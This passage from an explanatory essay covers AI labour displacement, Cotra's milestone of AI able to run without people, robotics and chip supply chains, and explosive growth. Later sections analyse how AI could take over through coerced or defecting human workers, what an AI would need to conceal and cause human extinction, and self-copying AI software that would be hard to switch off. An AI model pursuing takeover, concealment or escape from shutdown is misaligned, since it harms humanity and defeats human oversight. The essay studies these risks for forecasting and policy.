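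One reply is that adaptable AI would remove much of the delay. Firms are slow to adopt software partly because they have to reorganise their work around it, whereas an AI that learned like a new employee could fit into the existing organisation. New firms could also start without human staff and take customers from slower competitors. Robots would still take time to build, so physical work would probably change later. If some work always remains for people, a delay can also prevent wages from ever collapsing in Korinek and Suh's model, because it can give investment time to keep up with automation.

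### What employment data show in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers each month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could affect and compares the top 40% with the rest.

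Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

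The 19% gap can overstate the share of these jobs that AI has eliminated. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a less exposed job instead, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, so the gap counts the move twice. Employment of everyone aged 22 to 25 in the sample fell by only about 2%. The task model also predicts that displaced workers will move to other work when it is still available.

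Some evidence suggests AI is a cause. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. The gap also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms. But it shrank when they accounted for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show smaller gaps. The researchers call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

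*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer permanent contracts were ending as well, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively didn't differ significantly from that at other firms. When fewer people leave their jobs, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, so hiring can fall sharply without any fall in employment.

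Statistics Canada's findings are more reassuring about AI, though not about young people's prospects. Its *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. MoneySense reported the agency's later study of hiring under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. If youth hiring has also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, the cause is probably broader. CSLS (2026), a Canadian research centre, found that the weakness was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate exceeded 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers do the office work that language models are best at.

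In the US and France, the changes show up mainly in hiring. An Irish government report reached a similar conclusion, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*. A firm that wants fewer staff can stop replacing people who leave, so hiring may fall well before layoffs rise. But firms also stop hiring when they are unsure about the economy, which hurts young people most because they are the ones looking for a first job.

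### Why partial automation tells forecasters little

Even if AI caused the entire US gap, that wouldn't show AI was close to taking over most jobs, because past machines also displaced people from particular occupations. Strong employment is equally weak evidence that workers are safe, because partial automation can raise wages until shortly before they collapse. Korinek and Suh give an example with ten units of machinery per unit of labour and tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. Their formulas produce the following wages.

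| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 83% | 6.7 |
| 87% | 4.4 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

In this imaginary economy, wages rise more than sixfold as machines take over the first 80% of tasks, then lose almost all of that gain as machines take over the next 11 percentage points. More investment would delay the fall, and actual wages might follow a quite different path, but the example shows why a forecaster can't just assume that trends in wages or employment will continue.

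Tracking new kinds of work would be more useful. Researchers could record when an occupation appears, how many displaced workers enter it, and how long it takes before employers can use AI to do the work for less than they pay people. If that interval shrank from ten years to one across many occupations, reinstatement would be failing even if unemployment were still low. If displaced workers kept finding new jobs that lasted, high exposure scores would be less worrying.

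### What "irrecoverable" would require

Job losses can be massive without being permanent. In the bout-of-automation scenario, pay collapses but begins to recover within a decade because machines can't do everything and investment catches up. Recovery is possible even after full automation. If wages fell by 64% and better technology then raised them by 5% a year, they would return to their old level in about 21 years. Society could recover from such a fall, but a worker who was 50 when it happened would be about 71 by then.

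For the losses to last, AI would have to keep taking new jobs before people could settle into them, in physical work as well as office work. Compute and robots would also have to stay cheap enough to keep the wage ceiling below what people could live on or the legal minimum. Demand for human priests, performers and carers, together with jobs reserved by law for people, would have to remain too small to employ most of those who wanted work. If any of these conditions failed on a large enough scale, employment could recover.

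Governments could also replace lost wages without bringing back the jobs. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the income from it. Forecasters should therefore say whether they expect people to lose work, income or both. If they forecast irrecoverable job loss, they should also say how long it would last. For example, they might predict that for 20 consecutive years, fewer than half of the adults who want a job will be able to find one at a living wage, while AI does most of the new work created in that time.

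## What AI would need to run without people

AI could do most jobs and still depend on the people who did the rest. If they included the engineers who repair chip-making machines, the AI would not keep running for long without them. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a milestone that rules out this dependence. AI is self-sufficient if, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support it, it could go on making copies of itself after every human suddenly died, until growth reached hard physical limits on Earth or in space. Cotra expects that the AI would also become more capable, but doesn't require this, to keep the milestone as undemanding as possible.

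AI could also be self-sufficient while doing the work badly. Planned Obsolescence treats AI production, meaning everything that goes into making and running AI, as a sector with its own thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy. Barely self-sufficient AI corresponds roughly to adequacy. It might make chips far more slowly than today's industry, as long as it made them faster than they wore out.

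Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had earlier proposed a similar test as a definition of AGI. In the post that Coinlive quotes, he imagines that all humans disappear and the AI moves into a robot body. It counts as AGI if it can then continue civilisation independently. Buterin describes this as the change from a tool that relies on human input to "a self-sufficient life form", and admits that it is very hard to measure. His test is mainly about capability because he assumes the AI has a robot body, whereas Cotra counts only the robots and factories that exist when the people die. The two also differ on what has to survive, since AI that kept its chip factories running but let everything else fall into ruin would meet Cotra's definition but arguably not Buterin's.

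### Software that copies itself

Programs that copy themselves without help already exist. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark describes a research prototype of a computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines and then runs those models on the machines' chips. An AI agent could also spread legally, by earning money and renting servers.

An AI that copies itself doesn't add to the number of computers. People still generate the electricity, replace broken parts and keep the networks running. If they died, the copies would compete for a shrinking stock of working machines. The ability to copy itself may make an AI hard for people to switch off, but it doesn't bring the AI any closer to making chips.

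### From quartz to a working data centre

The AI production stack is everything needed to make and run AI. People are involved at every step.

| Step | What people do now | What machines would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz and silicon | Run mines and furnaces, test purity | Find and dig the ore, transport it, refine it to extreme purity |
| Wafers | Look after the equipment that grows, slices and polishes silicon crystals | Correct faults in the crystals, replace worn crucibles and saws |
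| Lithography and etching | Install and service the machines, trace the causes of defects | Diagnose and repair the machines, and eventually build new ones |
| Packaging | Set up the equipment that joins processors to memory, investigate failed tests | Align and bond the parts, adjust when materials vary |
| Power | Operate plants, deliver fuel, repair lines after storms | Do the same, often outdoors and far from a workshop |
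| Cooling | Fix leaks, clean filters, replace pumps | Find a leak in a crowded room before the chips overheat |
| Construction | Lay foundations, pull cables, weld pipes | Work on a site that changes every day |
| Repair | Replace failed servers and cables | Do the same, and repair the robots too |

The number of people working at each step is a poor guide to how hard it would be to do without them. Modern chip factories already move wafers between machines automatically. In the conversation with Cotra, Lee guesses that most routine work in these factories is automated and that people are there largely because machines sometimes need fixing. Each repair is different, so repairs are harder to automate than the routine work was.

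The table also leaves out a great deal of industry. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on wafers, and the most advanced ones have around 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. A robot that could replace any part in such a machine would still need somebody to make the part. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, doubted that one could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy.

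### Keeping hardware running, replacing it and adding more

If everyone died tonight, most AI would probably stop within days. Power stations would shut down as faults built up and fuel ran out, and a data centre's backup generators usually have fuel for only a few days. Much of the equipment would still be in good condition, judging by these rough figures for its working life.

| Equipment | Typical working life | What could stop it sooner |
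|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 5 to 6 years in company accounts, often longer in practice | Failed fans, pumps or power supplies |
| Gas power plant | 25 to 40 years | An interruption in the gas supply |
| Nuclear reactor | 40 years or more | Lack of new fuel, usually needed every 18 to 24 months |
| Solar panels | 25 to 30 years | Failure of the inverters that convert their current, often after 10 to 15 years |

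A data centre with its own solar panels, batteries and spare parts, and a few robots able to fit them, might therefore keep running for years without outside supplies. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and nothing replaced them, half would be left after about six and a half years and an eighth after 20. Running this way wouldn't count as self-sufficiency, but it could give AI time to fill the remaining gaps in the stack before its own hardware failed. Planned Obsolescence suggests that AI left without enough robots to maintain the power grid would struggle to build them quickly, though it might find a creative solution.

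Replacing worn-out AI chips takes far less production than the AI industry has today. Suppose there are 10 million AI chips and each lasts six years. Keeping the number steady takes about 1.7 million new chips a year. Growing it 3.3-fold in a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has been growing, takes another 23 million. An industry built for that growth could maintain the existing stock with about 7% of its output. But it would still need every kind of machine and material used in chipmaking, because even a factory that makes one wafer a day needs lithography, etching, pure chemicals and all the rest.

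Cotra's definition requires AI to make *more* copies of itself. At first it could do this without new hardware, by compressing itself into smaller models or making its code more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, it would have to mine, manufacture and build. To keep growing for long enough, it would also have to replace power sources and raw materials that ran short, and deal with heat and pollution from its own industry. Cotra adds that it may need to protect itself from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, and expects it to need science well beyond what people know today. These later demands are much harder to judge than the earlier ones, because nobody can list the inventions an AI civilisation would need after its first hundred years.

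### How much of itself a factory can make

The most detailed attempt to work out what a self-copying industry needs is a 1980 NASA summer study, presented in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). Its participants designed a factory to build copies of itself on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would land, dig up soil, extract materials from it, make parts and assemble them into machines, producing its own weight in machinery each year.

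The study's central idea is closure, the share of its own materials and parts that a system can make. The rest has to come from outside. If closure is C, then

tonnes of machines = tonnes of imported parts ÷ (1 − C)

Each tonne of imports supports ten tonnes of machines at 90% closure and 100 tonnes at 99%. That increase would greatly reduce the cargo rockets must carry to a Moon base, but it may not help AI without people, because nobody would be left to supply the imports. Parts left in warehouses would serve as a final shipment. At 90% closure, a thousand tonnes of them would support 10,000 tonnes of new machines, and then production would stop because new machines wouldn't work without the missing 10%.

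The last few percent are so hard partly because machines contain small amounts of many elements. The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. The total depends on which element is scarcest in the soil relative to the amount needed.

| Materials the factory is built from | Elements needed | Soil per kilogram of machinery at full closure |
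|---|---|---|
| Those in the team's own lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US use of non-fuel resources in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Average US industrial use, 1972 to 1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil were enough for 90% closure. The remaining 10% needed 10 to 1,000 times as much raw material. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% closure and import the rest from Earth as "vitamins".

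These quantities don't carry over to Earth, where geology has concentrated many rare elements in ores. But the ores are scattered across continents, so AI on Earth would have to run many distant mines and transport what they produce. The lunar design also shows that redesigning machines to use fewer and more common elements can make closure easier. AI that could work with worse chips and heavier motors might need a much smaller industry than ours.

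*Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that a fully closed factory has to make the tools that make its parts, as well as the parts. Those tools have parts of their own, which may need other tools. According to the NASA study, the list of parts ends only if each part adds, on average, less than one new part. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part. If each adds half a new part, the first 1,000 add 500, those add 250, and so on, and the list ends at 2,000. If each adds 0.9, the list ends at 10,000, and if each adds one, it never ends.

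Chips are so hard because they weigh little but take an enormous number of tools to make. A chip adds a few grams to a robot, so a factory that imported all its chips could still reach close to 100% closure by weight. To make the chips itself, it would need lithography machines and everything that goes into them. The NASA team listed microelectronics among the likely "vitamins", along with ball bearings and precision instruments. Later plans for lunar industry also leave electronics until late. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) argue that an industry could start with as little as 12 tonnes of equipment landed over about 20 years, making only some of its own parts at first and working up to full closure. People would initially operate the machines remotely. Clark summarises a plan in which factories make all their electronics locally only in the sixth of six generations of manufacturing.

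The NASA team concluded that full closure is possible in principle. Its best evidence was that the world economy, with people's help, already makes all the machines it uses. But the team couldn't say how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. If AI needs only a few hundred specialised factories, it could reach Cotra's milestone long before robots run most of the economy, but if it needs something nearly as varied as today's economy, robots would have to be almost everywhere first.

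### Where robots stand in late 2026

On November 10, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial of the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots made by Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts they made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran.

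If a robot picked one bracket a minute and failed 4% of the time, it would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. That may be acceptable with a person nearby to pick up dropped brackets. Without people, the robot would have to notice and correct each mistake itself, and the trial results don't show how often it does so.

Picking up brackets is also easier than most repairs. *Gemini Robotics 2*, DeepMind's previous version, came out in July. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists DeepMind's own results for a humanoid with multi-fingered hands. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag and 32% of attempts to use a dustpan. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* called the robots slow and clumsy at the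 fiddliest tasks. Maintenance involves at least as much putting together as taking apart, so the 36% score for screwing in a bulb is more relevant than the 92% for unscrewing one. DeepMind says version 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the task. Even if the rate for screwing in bulbs doubled to 72%, the robot would still fail more than a quarter of the time.

General-purpose language models can also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best in its simulated humanoid test, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. That is impressive for a model used mainly for writing and coding, though a simulation leaves out much of what makes physical work hard, such as worn joints and stuck bolts. Anthropic found in July that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly,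 but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned how to move. Even the best models still could not control a humanoid without such a controller, Anthropic added.

None of these tests measures how long a robot can work before it breaks, or whether another robot could repair it. Those may be the most important things to measure for AI that has to run without people.

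### Bodies or brains

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. Much of their disagreement is about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra leans towards the AI that controls them. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so if AI became good enough to use the existing bodies, it would have plenty of them. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on one charge and need repairs within days.

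Collier brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that robots lack even the sensors to collect the data that human touch relies on. Some recent evidence suggests that robots may need touch less than this implies. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of a set of robot challenges, who had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, after training its models on more demonstrations. Touch may still matter for other jobs, such as feeling when a screw thread has crossed.

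Better AI would help less with the repair problem that Lee raises. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns. If repairing it takes 10 hours of another robot's time, a tenth of the fleet's labour goes on repairs. If it takes 100 hours, repairs use up all the fleet's labour, and the fleet will shrink if it does any other work. Whatever labour is left has to run mines, power plants and chip factories, and make spare parts. Lee accepts that robots with poor hands could do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable enough, perhaps after someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

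Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate from yearly doublings in production once everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough. If production started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled every year, the total built would pass 10 million in the tenth year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but not that reliability improves predictably. He said that ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%, which means making a hundredth as many mistakes.

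Lee expects companies to prefer specialised robots that do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person on hand to carry the parts over or fix the machine. This is a good way to make money, but it doesn't lead to self-sufficiency because the person is still needed. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work. Computers first learned arithmetic and chess through separate programs, but later learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, through training on a very broad range of text. Cotra thinks physical work will follow the same pattern. The light-bulb results suggest that robots still have some way to go, but DeepMind's models already learn many tasks together.

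### Tacit knowledge and supply chains

Lee's other main argument is that AI might lack chip workers' tacit knowledge, their unwritten know-how. He questioned Cotra's reply that companies would profit from training AI on this knowledge. A chip factory without people would save some wages, but he doubted it would run much faster.

Cotra answered that the gain would come from more factories. AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their most advanced chips, and Collier noted that plans to build factories in the United States run into a shortage of workers with the right training. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable. That strengthens Cotra's case, because if scarce expertise limits chip production, companies have a strong reason to teach it to AI.

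The same incentive may not extend to the rest of the supply chain. Collier pointed out that the stack depends on thousands of components, and companies have less reason to train AI on the more obscure ones. A firm with 40 employees that makes one kind of valve may never earn enough from automation to pay for it. Cotra's argument here relies on AI that can learn unfamiliar work by trial and error. AI would also need this adaptability to take over most jobs, but it would have less time to learn here, because an AI that was slow to learn valve-making could lose its cooling system rather than just some sales.

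All this assumes that AI would rebuild human industry with robots in place of people. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might instead direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines could do without most of the stack. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to make a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Living things do show, however, that self-copying systems can be small and use common elements, whereas nobody has shown that a chip industry can be small.

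### How many people AI would still need

Cotra expects full self-sufficiency to come late and thinks weaker versions will probably be more relevant to policy. These versions are defined by how many people a given AI population still needs and how skilled those people have to be. In one, a thousand unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces while AI tells them what to do.

Lee thinks AI could run a society in this way a decade or more before robots could do everything cheaply enough, if people were willing to put up with it. But he expects it would take tens of millions of workers. Cotra explained that millions of robots would do most of the physical work and people would only fill the gaps. Lee still thought thousands of people would be too few, because the gaps are spread over the whole world. Someone has to climb the telephone pole, crawl under the floor to connect a cable, or be at a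 particular mine in Chile when a machine jams. If the stack had 20,000 sites and each needed five people on hand, that would be 100,000 people.

Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. To replace this guess with a measurement, Cotra wants someone to map the whole stack, recording what people and robots do at each step and how many people could disappear without affecting the AI. Repeating this every year would show whether the number of people needed was falling, which a demonstration of one robot can't do. Cotra would also track how good robot hands are and how many humanoid robots companies make. Lee would pay most attention to humanoids, especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remained essential.

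A forecast of this kind has to state how many AI systems must keep running, with how many people, and for how long. Running fewer AI systems takes less electricity and fewer replacement chips, but a chip factory needs roughly the same range of specialists whether it makes a thousand chips or a million. The length of time matters because a few hundred technicians might keep a data centre going for five years by using up spare parts, without being able to make any. For example, one could predict that by 2036 a million AI agents could keep running and replacing their hardware for 20 years with the help of 50,000 people who had no specialist training when they started.

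## What would follow if AI no longer needed people

If AI could run without even those 50,000 people, forecasters expect two consequences, either of which could come without the other. Machines could multiply without waiting for human workers, so the economy might grow far faster than it ever has. People could also lose their political power, or even their lives, because they would no longer be needed.

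### Growth without a labour limit

A country can build more factories every year, but it can't manufacture people to work in them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving argues that this is why today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. If robots could do all the work, an economy could manufacture its own workers and use most of its output to expand.

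Its growth would then depend on its doubling time, which is how long the machines take to build an equal number of machines, along with the mines, factories and power plants that those need. If the doubling time stays at T years, then

machines after t years = machines at the start × 2^(t/T)

In *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, Steve Newman imagines a trillion-dollar project that lands 10,000 robots on the asteroid Ceres in 2055, with mining and manufacturing equipment. Their number doubles every year, reaching about 10 million after ten years (10,000 × 2^10). Better materials and fusion power then cut the doubling time to six months, so the number doubles 20 times in the next ten years and reaches about 10 trillion (10 million × 2^20). Halfway through that second decade, there are only about 10 billion robots, a thousandth of the final number.

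Newman imagines Ceres as "noticeably depleted" by then, but more than 90,000 tonnes of material would remain for each robot. Heat would be a bigger problem. If each robot and its share of the factories and data centres used just one kilowatt, the surface of Ceres would have to reach about 230 °C to radiate the heat away. The robots would have to build enormous radiators, spread to other asteroids or stop multiplying. One of Newman's readers added that the scenario doesn't require AI as adaptable as people, only robots that can copy themselves efficiently and correct their own errors.

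### How fast machines could double on Earth

Binder estimated the doubling time from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. The estimate uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. With robots and chips in place of workers, Binder finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Robots and chips make up so little of total output that the result would barely change if they cost ten times as much. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the supply of goods for people.

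Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought reached a similar figure in 2025, estimating that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year using existing physical technology. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce without them, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They also discuss the case for doubling times of a week. Growth that fast could not last long, because one tonne of machines doubling every week would outweigh Ceres in about 14 months.

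Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ajeya Cotra for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that some people expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more.

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Size of the economy after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, typical of rich countries over the past century | 35 years | 1.06 times as large |
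| 41% | 2 years | 2.8 times |
| 100%, close to Binder's estimate | 1 year | 8 times |
| 1,000%, near the top of the range | 3.5 months | About 1,300 times |

Cotra traces the disagreement to two readings of history. Sceptics point out that growth stayed near 2% through the introduction of electricity, television and the internet. People who expect explosive growth look further back, to when growth was perhaps 0.1% a year, and see a long acceleration. Neither record is much of a guide, because every economy in both periods needed human workers.

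### Energy, materials, land and construction time

The first doublings would be slow because people would have to build the first robots. Even if suitable AI arrived today, Binder expects total production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The world also makes only enough precision gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

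Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, companies could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. If they made 10 million in 2031 and doubled production every year after that, the total number built would pass the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers in 2039. The 2030 estimate doesn't include the effect of robots building other robots, which would speed up production.

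Binder doubts that minerals would stop the growth, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest of the economy. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. However, a material that accounts for a small share of costs can still be hard to replace, and new mines often take more than a decade to open, partly because of exploration and permits.

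Energy would soon limit growth on Earth. The world uses about 20 terawatts, and seven doublings would raise that to about 2,500, with an economy more than 100 times its present size. If the energy came from nuclear plants, the waste heat alone would warm the planet more than a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would. Solar panels would mostly avoid this, but at an average of 40 watts per square metre they would cover about 40% of the Earth's land. Yearly doubling could therefore last only about seven years before machines took up space that people need to live, unless industry moved into space or used far less energy.

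Some jobs might still need people. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that the displaced workers can learn the remaining task and are willing to do it.

Governments could also ban such an economy. Binder thinks a ban would fail because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere, and any country that allowed one would soon be vastly richer. That may underestimate governments. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and chip-making machines, and countries that controlled those companies could delay everyone else, at least until somebody built a second supply chain.

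### How this differs from an explosion in software

An intelligence explosion in software can happen only if AI's ability to find new ideas improves faster than those ideas become harder to find. A machine economy can double without new ideas, because twice as many factories can build twice as many new factories. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software.

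However, the growth rate stays constant unless inventions shorten the doubling time, as they do on Ceres. A software explosion could also take place within existing data centres over a few months, perhaps without outsiders noticing, whereas nobody could hide thousands of new mines and power plants.

Rival countries would therefore see an industrial explosion coming, but might be unable to catch up. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start means producing four times as much, including weapons. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its economy every year while the others grew by 2%, it would outproduce all of them combined within two years.

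### Would killing everyone be suicide for AI?

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that if AI killed everyone while people still ran its power plants and chip factories, it would also destroy itself. AI with goals that depended on its own survival would therefore have to become self-sufficient before it could kill everyone and survive.

An earlier essay from AI Impacts, a research group, makes the same argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that losing to a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone falling dead within the same second. The essay adds that AI would have to test its skills before relying on them, and that people would notice an AI running its own power grid or making chips much more easily than they would notice deception. This warning would be less useful if Cotra is right that companies will automate those industries for profit, because AI could then get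 all the practice it needed through ordinary business.

AI would also gradually have less to lose by killing everyone as AI production moved from adequacy, where machines barely manage without people, to supremacy, where people only get in the way. The years in between may be the hardest to judge, because AI could survive without people but would still do much better with them.

AI could also hold power long before it was self-sufficient. Cotra accepts that AI might take over the world while people still did essential physical work, for pay or under threat. How feasible this is depends on how many people AI needs. AI Impacts notes that AI would have to win over everyone with the relevant skills, and they are scattered around the world. But in the conversation with Lee, Cotra warns that if AI came to need only thousands or hundreds of people, coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

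The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people. In the Observatory's view, AI could likewise take control first and cause extinction at any later time. The comparison makes conquest look too easy, since a German army was already in the country and AI without robots would need human soldiers. But it is plausible that AI would take control before it could survive without people, so precautions delayed until AI is self-sufficient could come too late. Cotra also says that safety measures shouldn't wait for self-sufficiency.

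The argument fails altogether for AI that doesn't need to survive. AI Impacts concedes that AI might have no long-term goals, or might commit something like murder-suicide. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says such an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to conceal its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without human support until nobody was left. The final requirement is much easier to meet than Cotra's, because the AI only has to outlast the last people. A few data centres with solar panels and spare parts might be enough, even if the AI couldn't make chips.

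AI could also miscalculate. It might overestimate its ability to repair a power grid or start a war it expected to contain. Vermeer's team concluded that none of the extinction scenarios it examined could happen by accident. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A miscalculation therefore seems more likely to cause a collapse that destroys both civilisation and the AI than to cause human extinction. AI would need to be self-sufficient only if it were to cause human extinction deliberately and survive it.

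### Being able to do without people is not a reason to harm them

Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that once machines surpass people throughout AI production and every country relies on an automated army, AI systems could easily take over the world "if they wanted to". Reaching the milestone wouldn't mean that they want to, since a motive would have to come from something else, such as flawed training, a human ruler's orders or competition for resources.

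*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers competition for land, energy and materials. People would be cheap to keep alive in a rapidly growing economy. If food costs $2 a day per person, feeding everyone costs about $6 trillion a year, around 5% of world output today. In an economy a thousand times as large, the same amount would be about 0.005% of output.

But somebody still has to be willing to pay to support people. Binder recalls that Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output tables, expected machines to replace human workers as they had replaced horses. The economy that replaced horses could easily have afforded to feed them all, but few owners had a reason to. Unlike horses, people own property and make laws, so a lot depends on whether they can keep doing both.

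### Losing bargaining power

People could lose their political power even if no one wanted to hurt them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, fight wars and staff the government. Citizens can vote a government out, but one that ignores them also risks strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. If AI did the work, those threats would lose their force, and elections might become less effective too.

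Replacing people in the army may matter most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how an arms race rewards speed and lethality, which can make a government seem irresponsible for keeping people in the chain of command. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army could refuse only if it were built to, and a ruler who feared a rebellion would have little reason to ask for that.

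Oil states are a partial test, since their governments are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes on workers. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens free health care and many public jobs but little say in government. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token, wrongly lists it with Venezuela and Oman as a country where most citizens live in abject poverty. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has shared its wealth widely and remained a democracy. The comparison suggests that institutions can survive if they are strong before the money arrives. This supports the paper's advice to tax AI early, while governments still need their citizens.

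Davidson raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems do what their owners ask, the income from them goes to people, and the heads of governments and AI companies have no reason to give up control. Some people would stay powerful, so the danger is extreme concentration of power, in which most people could still lose theirs. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He finds a general loss of power more plausible if AI is slightly misaligned and competition leads people to tolerate it.

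*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers that people would still elect representatives and regulate AI. But an election changes a government only if officials and soldiers accept the result, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that elections would still work this way once machines had replaced those officials and soldiers.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. They show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies have provoked protest, political movements and conflict. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly. But resistance would be most effective early, while a strike could still shut down a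 port or a power station.

Permanent disempowerment also requires more than dependence on AI. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people must lose their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to regain it. A country that let AI run its tax office but could still replace the system after an election would not be permanently disempowered.

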